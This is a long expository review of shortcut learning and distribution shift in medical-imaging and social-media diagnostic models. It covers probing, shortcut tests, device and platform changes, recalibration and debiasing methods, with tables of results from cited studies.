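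An embedding might have two numbers, one for the lesion and one for the camera, with a final score of 1 × lesion + 0 × camera. A probe could then identify the camera perfectly, even though changing the camera would not affect the score. Achara and colleagues found something similar in chest X-ray models. A probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the skewed model's embeddings and 0.91 from the balanced model's, although the balanced model was much more accurate for its worst-served group.

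In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether the amount of information a network encodes about a patient's age affects its predictions. They gave the network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for age. During training, they varied how strongly the age output influenced the layers that both outputs shared, to strengthen or weaken the network's encoding of age. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125 per experiment.

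For each network, they measured how well a probe predicted age and how much its error rates varied with patients' age. If age serves as a shortcut, the error rates of networks that encode it more strongly should vary more with age. A positive correlation in the table below means that they did.

| Task and training data | Age gap between people with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
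|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, data skewed by age | 11 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid, data balanced by age | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 19 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The comparison between training on skewed and on balanced data is the most convincing part. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 47% per decade of age after training on skewed data, but by only 1.6% after training on balanced data. A probe alone would not have distinguished the two groups of networks.

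The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not explain the uneven errors, even though acne is strongly linked to age and the network encodes age. But the correlation for acne (0.18) is too close to the one for fluid (0.22) to support opposite conclusions. The p-values reflect variation between trained networks, not between patients, so training more networks could have made the acne result significant.

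Researchers could use the same procedure for cameras or sites if they had recorded which one each image came from. They would then check whether error rates differ more across cameras or sites as the network encodes that information more strongly. They would have to train the network many times, which takes a lot of computation, and the result would apply to the training set-up rather than to one finished model.

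Collections of detectors that work on embeddings alone need fewer resources, but they raise many false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 20 methods in one software package and benchmarked 13 of them. Three methods reported a cue every time on artificial embeddings that contained none. Between 6 and 8 of the 13 methods detected sex as a cue in CheXpert X-rays, but only 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did so when those three were excluded.

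Probes in that benchmark detected sex but missed race, while other methods flagged both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race in a more complicated form, which a simple probe would miss. That could be so, but some of the flags may also be false. Five methods accounted for many of the flags on medical images, and four of those five had reported a nonexistent cue every time in at least one artificial test. The team recommends looking for agreement between methods and cautions that detecting an attribute in an embedding does not show that a model relies on it. The benchmark covered sex, age and race, but not cameras or sites.

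### Predicting something the image should not reveal

Another approach is to train a network on a target that has no plausible connection with the image. In 2024, Hill and colleagues trained one to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided eating refried beans. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the network was moderately accurate and produced spurious heat maps for its predictions.

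The network could have predicted whether patients ate beans from signs of their age, sex, weight or region. Diet varies with all of these, and they may affect how the knee looks or determine which clinic took the X-ray. Beans themselves presumably don't change the knee. The result is a warning for other studies of the same images, because predicting a disease only about as well as diet is very little evidence that a network detects the disease itself.

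If a network can predict something the image shouldn't reveal, such as the patient's diet, that doesn't show which cue it used or whether a diagnostic model would use it too. Failure to predict diet doesn't rule out a shortcut in the diagnostic model either. If a clinic used one machine mainly for patients with arthritis, a model could use signs of that machine in the image to predict arthritis, even if those signs were unrelated to diet.

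A stricter variant assigns each person a label by coin toss. No image can contain information about that label, so accuracy on new people should be about 50%. If accuracy is well above that, the same people are probably in both the training and test data.

### Testing the model somewhere else

An external test usually takes the most effort, because it needs new images with reliable diagnoses. Like hiding the anatomy, it can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of. But a drop in performance may be due to differences in patients, labels or image processing, as with the COVIDx model.

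A fall in performance on images from another collection can be hard to interpret. Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on such images. For fluid around the lungs, networks trained on whole X-rays had an AUC of 0.72 there, while those trained on X-rays with the rectangle containing the lungs removed fell from at least 0.85 to 0.58. This fall would be expected if the margins contained cues specific to the original collection. But the external images were whole, and the second group of networks had never been trained on whole images, which could also have lowered their AUC.

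Good external results can also be misleading if the shortcut exists at both sites. If every collapsed lung in the NIH test set had come with a chest drain, the external AUC would have been 0.81, matching the networks' AUC on the mixed images from CheXpert. The networks would have seemed to transfer perfectly, although their AUC for NIH patients without a drain was 0.66. Brightness could cause the same problem if both hospitals used portable machines for their sickest patients and those machines produced paler images.

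The labels in two datasets can also share a bias. The whole-image glaucoma network's AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.65 on external data. Sourget and colleagues note that clinicians may tend to label large discs as glaucoma and small ones as healthy. If the clinicians who labelled both datasets did so, a network that relied on disc size would do well on both.

An external test is therefore more informative if researchers first check whether the link between the cue and the diagnosis differs between the two sites. If the link is equally strong at both, they can still compare cases where the cue and the diagnosis agree with cases where they conflict, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did.

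### Which tests suit a social media model?

Reece and Danforth's depression model takes averages and counts instead of pixels, which makes some of these tests easier. Retraining it without hue, saturation and value (brightness) would show how much colour contributed to its score. Lowering the brightness of every user-day by 0.012, the gap between the two groups, would show whether a difference of that size affects its output. Retraining it with a random label for each of the 166 participants could help show whether splitting the data by user-days let the model recognise individual people.

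Other tests are hard to apply here. Nobody knows which parts of a holiday photo are irrelevant to depression, so researchers can't do the equivalent of removing the lungs from an image. They could compare conflicting cases, but dividing the 71 depressed participants by brightness would leave only about 35 in each half.

| Test | What a positive result shows | Could it be run on a social media model? |
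|---|---|---|
| Simple model on colour and brightness averages | The data contain a usable cue | Yes, with users kept apart in training and test data |
| Hiding the relevant anatomy | The model can use something outside it | No, since no part of a photo is known to be irrelevant |
| Keeping a patch of background | The dataset, or the trained model if it is not retrained, contains a cue in colour or texture | Only for models that process pixels, and hard to interpret |
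| Changing brightness, contrast or saturation | The output depends on that property | Yes, by editing the photos or the averages |
| Comparing agreeing and conflicting cases | The model does worse when the cue misleads | Yes, but it needs many users |
| Varying how strongly the network encodes a camera or site | The encoded information affects errors | Only for neural networks, and only if phones or filters are on record |
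| Predicting an irrelevant target | The images reveal more than they should | Yes, including a coin-toss label for each user |
| External test | The performance does not carry over | Yes, but it needs new users with confirmed diagnoses |

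## What happens when users, platforms or cameras change?

A model usually stays the same after training, while the cameras, apps and habits that produce its images keep changing. If a change affects everyone's images equally, the model can still rank people as well as before, but its cut-off will be wrong. A change that affects the images of ill and healthy people differently can make the ranking less accurate, which moving the cut-off won't fix.

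### When everyone's photos become more vivid

The saturation figures from Hänsel and colleagues can illustrate the cut-off problem. As before, the rule flags everyone below 80.8, the midpoint between the averages for patients (77.6 out of 255) and healthy volunteers (83.9). Its sensitivity and specificity are both about 60%. The standard deviation is 11.9 points, so the averages are 0.53 standard deviations apart.

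Now suppose an update to the app makes all photos more vivid, and nobody adjusts the cut-off. With the shift measured in standard deviations:

sensitivity = Φ(0.53/2 − shift)

specificity = Φ(0.53/2 + shift)

| Change in everyone's saturation | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by half a standard deviation | 78% | 41% | 0.65 |
| None | 60% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Up by half a standard deviation (6 points) | 41% | 78% | 0.65 |
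| Up by one standard deviation (12 points) | 23% | 90% | 0.65 |

An increase of 6 points would be hard to see in a photo, but the rule would miss 59% of patients instead of 40%. The AUC wouldn't change, because adding the same amount to everyone leaves their order unchanged. Youden's J would also stay at about 0.2, so a study that reported only J or the AUC would not reveal the problem. Raising the cut-off by 6 points would fix it completely.

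Real updates are unlikely to change everyone's photos by the same amount. An app that multiplies every pixel's saturation by 1.1 leaves black-and-white photos at zero, so average saturation would rise less for people who post many of them, and the order of users would change a little.

### When only healthy people change their habits

Suppose instead that people without the condition start making a share f of their colour photos black and white, while patients post as before. The healthy group's average saturation then falls to 83.9 × (1 − f). When f is 7.5%, or about one photo in 13, the two groups have the same average and the AUC is 0.5. At 15%, the healthy average is 71.3, well below the patients', and the AUC is 0.35 if the spread stays the same. The old cut-off still flags 60% of patients, but specificity drops to 21%.

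Changing the cut-off would not help, because at any cut-off the rule now flags a larger share of healthy people than of patients. Flagging people with vivid photos instead would work while the fashion lasted, but someone would first have to notice that the ranking had reversed.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) names several kinds of distribution shift. Acquisition shift is a change in scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol. The others are changes in how common the condition is in the data (prevalence shift), how people label the images (annotation shift), who the patients are (population shift) and how the condition shows itself (manifestation shift). An app that starts making photos more vivid is a clear case of acquisition shift. A filter that catches on only among healthy people is harder to classify, because it changes how images are made but its effect depends on the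 diagnosis.

### What changed on Instagram

Until August 2015, Instagram posts had to be square. When Instagram (2015) introduced portrait and landscape formats, it said nearly one in five posts were not square. Users could fit such a photo into a square by adding white or black bars. A photo in the common 4:3 shape fills 75% of a square, so white bars would raise an average value (brightness) of 0.54 to about 0.66 and lower an average saturation of 0.35 to about 0.26. By comparison, the brightness gap between depressed and healthy participants in Reece and Danforth's study was 0.012.

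Their participants' photos came from both before and after this change, as did those in the study by Hänsel and colleagues. Hänsel and colleagues excluded posts from before 2016 when comparing the shapes of photos, but not when comparing colours. Neither study shows how many photos had bars, or whether one group used them more.

The Next Web reported that the same update gave Instagram videos, which previously had their own effects, the same filters as photos, with adjustable strength. We can infer little about colour from a record that somebody used a filter if the filter could have been at 10% or full strength.

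A more abrupt change came on 2 June 2020, when millions of people posted plain black squares in protest against racism and police violence. A black square has a value of 0, so adding one to a person's 122 earlier photos, averaging 0.54, lowers the average by 0.004, about a third of the gap in Reece and Danforth's data. If a model works with days instead of people, its input for that day would be completely black. The squares would also have affected some groups more than others, because taking part depended on age, country and politics.

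Researchers have also lost much of the data they would need to track such changes. *instagram graph api updates* (2018), a notice from Instagram's owner, Facebook, set out a plan to withdraw in stages, by early 2020, the interface that outside software used to read Instagram data. In April 2018 the company abruptly cut off access to follower lists, likes and public comments, according to MacRumors' *instagram disables third party app apis* (2018), and it planned to end access to public posts that December. A later interface, Basic Display, has returned only error messages since 4 December 2024, according to Meta's developer page *Media*.

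The inputs to Reece and Danforth's model included likes and comments, so it could not have run unchanged after April 2018. Filter names are also hard to get. Meta's *Instagram Platform* lists them among the fields developers lose when they move from an older advertising interface, though researchers had used a different interface. Participants can still download and donate their own archives, but the archives that Hänsel and colleagues received contained no filter data.

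### Automatic processing and AI-made pictures

Phones now automate many of the choices that photographers used to make. Since 2019, for example, new iPhones have automatically used a night mode that brightens photos taken in dim light. If depressed people take more photos at night, as some researchers suspect, a feature like this would shrink the difference in brightness between their photos and other people's without any change in their behaviour. People who keep their phones for longer would also get the feature later.

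AI-made pictures further weaken the link between a picture's colours and its owner, because the software chooses most of the colours. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 the single-word prompt "Depression" 100 times, half through the consumer app and half through the developer interface. On a scale from 0 to 255, average brightness was 64.6 for the app's videos and 53.5 for those made through the developer interface. Average saturation did not differ significantly.

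The two sets of videos differed in brightness by 11 points despite sharing a prompt and an underlying model, whereas the groups in Reece and Danforth's study differed by about 3 points. The app's videos also grew brighter as they went on, because 78% of them had a recovery story, compared with 14% of the others. Anyone who posted one would be sharing the product's default story about depression as well as their own choice of subject. The researchers did not test a diagnostic model on the videos.

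Labels could help keep such pictures out of an analysis. Meta's *Changelog for Instagram Platform* records that in June 2026 Instagram's developer interface gained a field that marks posts as AI-generated. The field depends on users disclosing this themselves, so undisclosed AI-generated pictures would remain in the data.

No published study appears to have measured how the new formats, filters, black squares, phone processing or AI-made pictures affected a model that predicts a diagnosis from photos. The calculations above show only that these changes are large enough to matter. The best measurements come from hospitals, where researchers know which machine took each image.

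### New machines and software in breast screening

In 2022 and 2023, a breast-screening programme in the Swiss canton of St Gallen used three types of X-ray machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran 22,673 of the programme's examinations through one commercial AI system that scores each from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, scores on the Philips machines were still about 10 points lower on average than on the other two.

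The researchers chose the cut-off with the highest Youden's J, first for all the machines together and then for each one.

| Machine | Sensitivity and specificity, shared cut-off of 23 | Own cut-off | Sensitivity and specificity, own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5%, 76.9% | 37 | 87.8%, 87.6% |
| GE | 90.5%, 77.6% | 30 | 90.5%, 83.1% |
| Philips | 65.7%, 95.4% | 16 | 77.1%, 92.0% |

With the shared cut-off, the AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips machines, compared with 8 with a separate cut-off. A clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the old cut-off could therefore miss more cancers, yet the system might seem to have improved because it would raise fewer alarms.

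Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machines remained poor even with a separate cut-off, and that some programmes may have to stop using the AI on certain devices. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the difference in scores. There were only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity could be from 60% to 90%, and the average of sensitivity and specificity was only two or three percentage points lower than on the other machines. The team also chose the cut-offs on the same examinations used to test them, which makes all three cut-offs look more accurate than they are.

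A software update on an existing machine can have a similar effect. In a Scottish screening programme, technicians upgraded the software on four mammography units at different times. When a commercial AI system was later tested on the stored images, its monthly recall rate would have been 8% to 13% before the upgrades and 24% to 39% after them. The AI had not changed, and the radiologists' recall rate stayed about the same. Because the upgrades were staggered, another cause, such as a change in the women attending, is unlikely. The AI's AUC over the whole period was 0.95, so it ranked cases well despite its poor cut-off.

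Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on images from Swedish screening programmes. When they set the cut-off on GE images and used it on Philips images, the systems found 11% to 33% more cancers, but false alarms rose by 63% to 442%. When they swapped the manufacturers, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers.

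Philips images tended to get higher scores than GE images in the Swedish data but lower scores in St Gallen. This reversal may come from the AI systems or from the particular models of machine. Either way, knowing the manufacturer is not enough to predict whether a cut-off will be too high or too low.

Schurz and colleagues also selected images so that the machine depended on the diagnosis. When the images of women with cancer came from Philips machines and those of healthy women from GE machines, the AUC rose, and when they swapped the two, it fell. The AUC also rose when they took cancers from the early years and healthy women from the later ones, and fell with the reverse. The team attributes the effect of year mainly to changes in machine models and software versions. In the autism study described earlier, the photos of the two groups also came from different periods.

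A change in conditions can also stop a model from giving any answer. In 2020, Beede and colleagues described how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The system rejected poor-quality images, and some clinics had no room that the nurses could darken properly. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but patients whose images were rejected could be sent to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see no sign of disease.

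### When the diagnosis goes out of date

Labels can become outdated, just as images can. A person who had depression in 2014 may be well in 2019, but a dataset that records only the diagnosis will still label them as depressed.

Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, studied this using a widely shared dataset of tweets from people who had said on Twitter that they had a diagnosis of depression, and from a comparison group. They collected later tweets from the same people, divided all the tweets into three periods and trained a model on the words from each period. They tested the models only on people who were not in the training data. The table shows the models' AUCs.

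| Trained on tweets from | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The oldest model did about as well on later tweets as models trained on those tweets, so retraining on newer data brought no clear benefit.

One of the researchers then read the tweets that had contributed most to a prediction of depression, up to 30 per person in each period. The share of people in the depression group who showed at least some evidence of depression fell from 76% in the first period to 45% in the second and 39% in the third. Such judgements are uncertain, and other readers agreed with them only moderately.

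The AUC fell much less than these percentages would suggest. Suppose that the model can recognise only people who still show evidence of depression, and that the others look just like the comparison group. The AUC's distance above 0.5 should then shrink in proportion to the share who show evidence:

expected AUC in 2018–2021 = 0.5 + (0.71 − 0.5) × 0.39 / 0.76 ≈ 0.61

The actual figure was 0.68. The readers may have missed some signs of depression, but Harrigian and Dredze suspect the model also relied on lasting differences between the groups. People who had announced their diagnosis tended to share other private matters, such as family conflicts and drug use, and often seemed irritable. The depression group also included many fans of particular pop stars, whose tweets the researchers had tried to filter out before training. A model that detects openness or irritability could remain accurate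 for years after many of the people it flags have recovered.

The concern about ageing labels applies equally to photos, because Reece and Danforth also gave every day of a person's posting history the same label. The stable AUC may not carry over to photos, since a new phone or filter can suddenly change the colours of all of a person's new photos, while vocabulary changes gradually. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with photos.

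### People who know what the model measures

In 2016, journalists covering the Instagram study reported that black-and-white filters might be a sign of depression. Anyone who remembers this and thinks an employer or insurer is checking their photos can choose another filter.

In the saturation example, the average patient could move from 77.6 to the cut-off of 80.8 by making their photos only 4% more vivid. If all patients made their photos 8% more vivid, their average would match the healthy group's and the AUC would be 0.5. Some people might edit in the other direction, for instance if a low score helped them get treatment or time off work.

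Unlike a software update, this kind of editing mainly affects people who have a reason to do it, and that reason may depend on the diagnosis. It can therefore damage the model's ranking of patients as well as its cut-off. Nobody appears to have measured how often people would do this or how much it would reduce accuracy. The risk should be lower in a clinic whose patients want an accurate answer, and lower still for newborn jaundice, where the app takes its own photos beside a colour card.

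### Recalibrating without new diagnoses

The obvious way to recalibrate a model is to choose a new cut-off using new images with confirmed diagnoses, but in breast screening it can take months or years to find out who had cancer.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a method that needs no new diagnoses. It compares the scores from a new scanner with those from the scanner on which developers set the cut-off, and matches them by rank:

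corrected score = the old scanner's score at the same percentile

A score higher than 90% of the new scanner's scores, for example, becomes the score that was higher than 90% of the old scanner's.

The team, several of whom worked for a maker of mammography AI, trained a breast-cancer model and set its cut-off on images from Hologic scanners. On images from an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, the correction raised Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.30 to 0.65. On Siemens and GE scanners, J stayed at about 0.6, but the correction brought sensitivity and specificity closer to the intended balance. About 250 women's examinations from the new scanner were enough to make the correction.

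In a simulated software update that sharpened the images, the method also restored the balance quickly. But because it relied on scores from the previous two weeks, the 250 patients in the simulation's first week after the update would still have received uncorrected scores. A clinic that knew about the update beforehand could wait for new scores before using the model again.

Matching scores by percentile cannot improve the AUC, because it never changes anyone's rank. In the example where healthy people adopt black-and-white photos, it would leave sensitivity and specificity at about 40% each if the groups are of equal size, so the rule would still be worse than a coin toss.

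Matching percentiles also relies on the condition being about as common in the new data as in the old. Suppose developers set the saturation cut-off on equal numbers of patients and volunteers, where it flags half of them, and then use it in a population where 1% are ill. The photos themselves have not changed, so the original cut-off still has 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Matching the percentiles would make the rule flag half of this population too, raising sensitivity to about 70% but lowering specificity to 50%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against using the method automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown.

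*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell whether the images have changed, the share of ill people has changed, or both. The method needs no diagnoses and worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Detecting a change in the images does not show whether the model still ranks people as well as before.

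### Watching for changes

*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends scanning the same reference slide before and after an equipment change and measuring the difference in colour. For a replacement scanner of the same model, a limited check of the colours and the AI's output may be enough, but a new model needs a full revalidation. Laboratories can also process some slides on both the old and new systems and compare the results.

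Researchers who study social media could upload the same test photos to Instagram every month and measure the processed images. This would reveal changes in Instagram's processing, but not the effects of new phones or fashions, because the test photos would stay the same.

For those, researchers would have to track the averages of users' own photos, which can be misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose 1% of users are ill. Under one fashion, everybody makes 15% of their photos black and white, while under another, only healthy users do.

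| Who adopts black and white | Average saturation of all users | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 83.8 | 0.65 |
| Everybody | 71.3 | 0.62 |
| Only healthy people | 71.4 | 0.35 |

Both fashions would trigger nearly identical alarms, although the model would remain nearly as useful as before in one case and would tend to give healthy people higher risk scores than ill people in the other. Distinguishing the two cases would require new diagnoses. Interviews with 50 ill and 50 healthy users would easily reveal a fall in the AUC from 0.65 to 0.35, but could not reliably detect a fall to 0.60, because the standard error would be about 0.05.

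Hospital monitoring is often less systematic than this. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, radiology departments frequently rely on informal staff feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm, and many of their checks depend on confirmed diagnoses. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. They note that few other hospitals have published such accounts.

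*High Time for Pathology AI* cites research in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, from several fields, got worse over time, but it cautions that this is not an estimate for pathology. The paper recommends finding the cause of an alarm before retraining the model. If a scanner's software has shifted every score, a new cut-off may be enough. If a new scanner happens to serve mostly ill patients, retraining on its images could teach the model to recognise the scanner rather than the disease.

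## Can processing or training remove the reliance?

Developers can try to prevent a brightness or colour shortcut when they collect images, process them or train the model. Most methods work only if someone has identified the misleading cue and recorded it for each image. None can separate a scanner's effect from the disease's if all the ill patients went through one scanner and all the healthy people through another.

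### Collecting balanced images

The safest approach is to photograph ill and healthy people with the same equipment in the same months, so that the camera is not linked to the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 model on patients from one group of hospitals and another on a mixed collection. The first worked far better elsewhere, although image processing may also have contributed to the difference.

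Developers who combine images from several hospitals can instead make the condition equally common in each hospital's share of the data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on four public collections of chest X-rays. They trained networks on one hospital's images, then on two hospitals' images together. For each network, they measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at both hospitals and recorded the lowest of the four figures.

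Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be predicted correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others, which is consistent with the network using the hospital as a shortcut.

To balance the data, the team discarded images without the condition from the hospital where it was rarer. This can waste most of a collection. An enlarged heart appears in 17% of the images in one collection and 2.5% of the 113,000 images in another, so matching the two rates means discarding about 96,000 images from the second.

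Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of the balanced networks beat the one trained on a single hospital. It also made results worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had helped. Lost data explains part of this, since balanced training on two hospitals did worse than training on one in 27% of comparisons, but in only 16% when the training sets were the same size.

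### Evening out brightness

Converting photos to greyscale removes hue and saturation but keeps differences in brightness, which can be informative on their own. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites research in which a model recognised patients' race from the histograms of their X-rays, which count the pixels at each grey level.

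Histogram equalisation removes many of these differences by replacing each pixel's value with its rank:

new value = 255 × share of pixels in the image that are no brighter

Histogram equalisation resets each pixel's brightness according to its rank in the image, so a pixel at the 90th percentile becomes about 230 on a scale of 0 to 255, whatever its original value. Brightening the whole X-ray or stretching its contrast beforehand doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the result stays the same unless some pixels reach pure black or white. But equalisation also removes part of the visible sign of a disease that whitens both lungs evenly.

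*Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022) shows that two collections of X-rays were easy to tell apart by brightness and contrast until equalisation removed the difference. According to *Full-resolution Lung Nodule Segmentation from Chest X-ray Images using Residual Encoder-Decoder Networks* (2023), equalisation helped models work on new data when researchers also isolated the lungs and suppressed the ribs, but that result does not show how much equalisation contributed.

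Sutariya and Petersen tested CLAHE, a local version of histogram equalisation that equalises small tiles separately and limits the increase in contrast. They trained networks to diagnose chest conditions, then used a probe to see how well the networks' embeddings predicted race. They also tried cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs and blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. The table gives the AUCs.

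| Processing | Race, same source | Race, external | Diagnosis, same source | Diagnosis, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Blacking out | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

CLAHE changed almost nothing. The researchers recommend cropping because it lowered the external AUC for race with little loss of diagnostic performance. However, race was as easy to predict as before on images from the original source. Cropping may therefore have made the race probe transfer less well without removing much information about race. The study also did not measure how much the diagnoses depended on brightness.

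Processing can even add a cue if developers apply it unevenly. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), a model identified which smoothing filter the researchers had used on an X-ray, with an AUC of 0.73 in the hardest version of the task and 0.98 in the easiest. If one hospital smooths its images and has more patients with the disease, the smoothing becomes a cue to it.

### Correcting colour in skin photographs and tissue slides

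Colour constancy methods estimate the colour of the light in a photo and then remove it. *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of the Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (2017) describes a common one, Shades of Gray. For each of the red, green and blue channels:

estimated light = (average of pixel value^p)^(1/p)

The method then scales the channels so that the three estimates are equal. A higher p gives bright pixels more influence, and p = 1 gives the ordinary average. Suppose p is 1 and a close-up of skin has average channel values of (180, 130, 110). Multiplying the channels by 0.78, 1.08 and 1.27 brings all three averages to 140, which is grey. The same photo taken under a bluish lamp would also become grey on average, so the effect of the lamp disappears.

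Correcting an image by its average colour cannot distinguish a reddish lamp from inflamed skin, because both make the average redder. The colour cards used for jaundice make it possible to tell the two apart.

*Issues in Melanoma Detection* cites a comparison in which four colour constancy methods raised the sensitivity and specificity of a melanoma classifier, with Shades of Gray doing best. It is less clear how much these methods help current networks. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, published in 2026, used colour constancy as one step in a fixed sequence and left open whether that step was necessary, redundant or harmful.

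Stain normalisation recolours each tissue slide image to match a reference slide. Reinhard's method matches the average and spread of each colour channel. Macenko's method estimates the colours of the two dyes and how much of each is in every pixel, then redraws the image with the reference slide's dye colours.

*What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) compared both with no normalisation on breast cancer slides. The analysis recovered at least five of six known cancer genes in every condition, but the way it grouped the tissue changed almost completely. Agreement between the groupings with and without Macenko normalisation was 0.10, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance.

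*SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional normalisation shifts the embeddings of even those networks that are fairly robust to stain, which may mean that it alters more than colour. The shift alone does not prove this, because removing an unwanted stain signal would also change the embeddings. Normalisation can also leave cues behind, as Howard and colleagues' networks could still identify the hospital afterwards.

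### Random changes during training

Augmentation changes an image's brightness, contrast or colour by a random amount, unrelated to the diagnosis, each time the model trains on it. This makes the cue useless for training, though it remains in the original images.

Suppose ill patients' X-rays are on average 2 grey levels brighter than healthy people's, with a standard deviation of 1 level within each group. Mean brightness alone then gives an AUC of 0.92. If the software adds a random brightness shift to each image during training, with a standard deviation of 20 levels, that AUC drops to 0.53. Relying on mean brightness then no longer reduces the training error much. A lesion is still brighter than its surroundings, because the shift affects both equally.

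The random changes have to be large compared with the difference they are meant to hide, and they have to affect the same property. Varying brightness, for example, does not hide a difference in sharpness. To make the changes realistic, *Data-Driven Color Augmentation Techniques for Deep Skin Image Analysis* (2017) based them on colour constancy estimates from the training photos.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Drop the shortcuts* that augmentation made medical imaging models fairer and less able to detect race. But Young and colleagues found with their melanoma networks that augmentation does not guarantee stable predictions.

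Researchers can also train on real variation in stains and scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used slides of the same tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and digitised on seven scanners. For each small piece of tissue, a network had to find the matching piece among 900 from a single slide with a different stain, scanner or both. Because all 900 shared the same stain and scanner, recognising either could not help the network find the match.

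The researchers applied this training to seven existing pathology networks. They then looked in other data for similar images that showed either the same tissue class from another hospital or a different class from the same hospital. The share showing the same class from another hospital was between 0.47 and 0.86 across the networks before this training, and between 0.84 and 0.91 after it. The improvement is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same measure to choose which version of each network to keep. All seven networks also did better on average in separate tests of cancer classification and gene activity, although several networks' probabilities became less reliable.

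### Reweighting and separating features

Reweighting gives more weight to training images in which brightness conflicts with the diagnosis. If the two agree in 95% of images, each conflicting image gets 19 times the weight of an agreeing one, or appears 19 times as often. Brightness and diagnosis are then unrelated in the weighted data. In the simple two-feature model used earlier to explain simplicity bias, the brightness weight would be zero after the first training step. However, a network may memorise the few conflicting images because it is shown them so often.

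Other methods change what the network encodes. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the source of the image from the embedding, and the main network incurs a penalty when it succeeds:

total error = error on the diagnosis − λ × error on the source

Disentanglement splits the embedding into two parts, one for the disease and one for the source, and penalises statistical dependence between them. One measure of dependence, distance correlation, is high when pairs of images that are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other.

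Müller and Berens compared these methods in their 2026 benchmark. In the training data, they made each diagnosis agree with a second property in 95% of images. For chest X-rays, they paired fluid around the lungs with the patient's sex. For cross-sectional scans of the retina, they paired drusen, deposits that form beneath the retina, with an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of detail to imitate a difference in how the scans were made. They also used handwritten digits with thin or thick lines.

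The table gives the AUCs for the two medical tasks when the link was absent from the test data and when it was reversed.

| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Retina, no link | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing (repeating the exceptions) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
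| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information (another dependence measure) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (a third) | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with disentanglement. The retinal results support this, because adding distance correlation raised the AUC in the reversed test from 0.90 to 0.98. On X-rays, the two AUCs were 0.84 and 0.85, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. But the combination removed more information about sex. A simple classifier could predict sex from the disease part of the embedding 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes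 to train on X-rays, compared with 3 for the combination.

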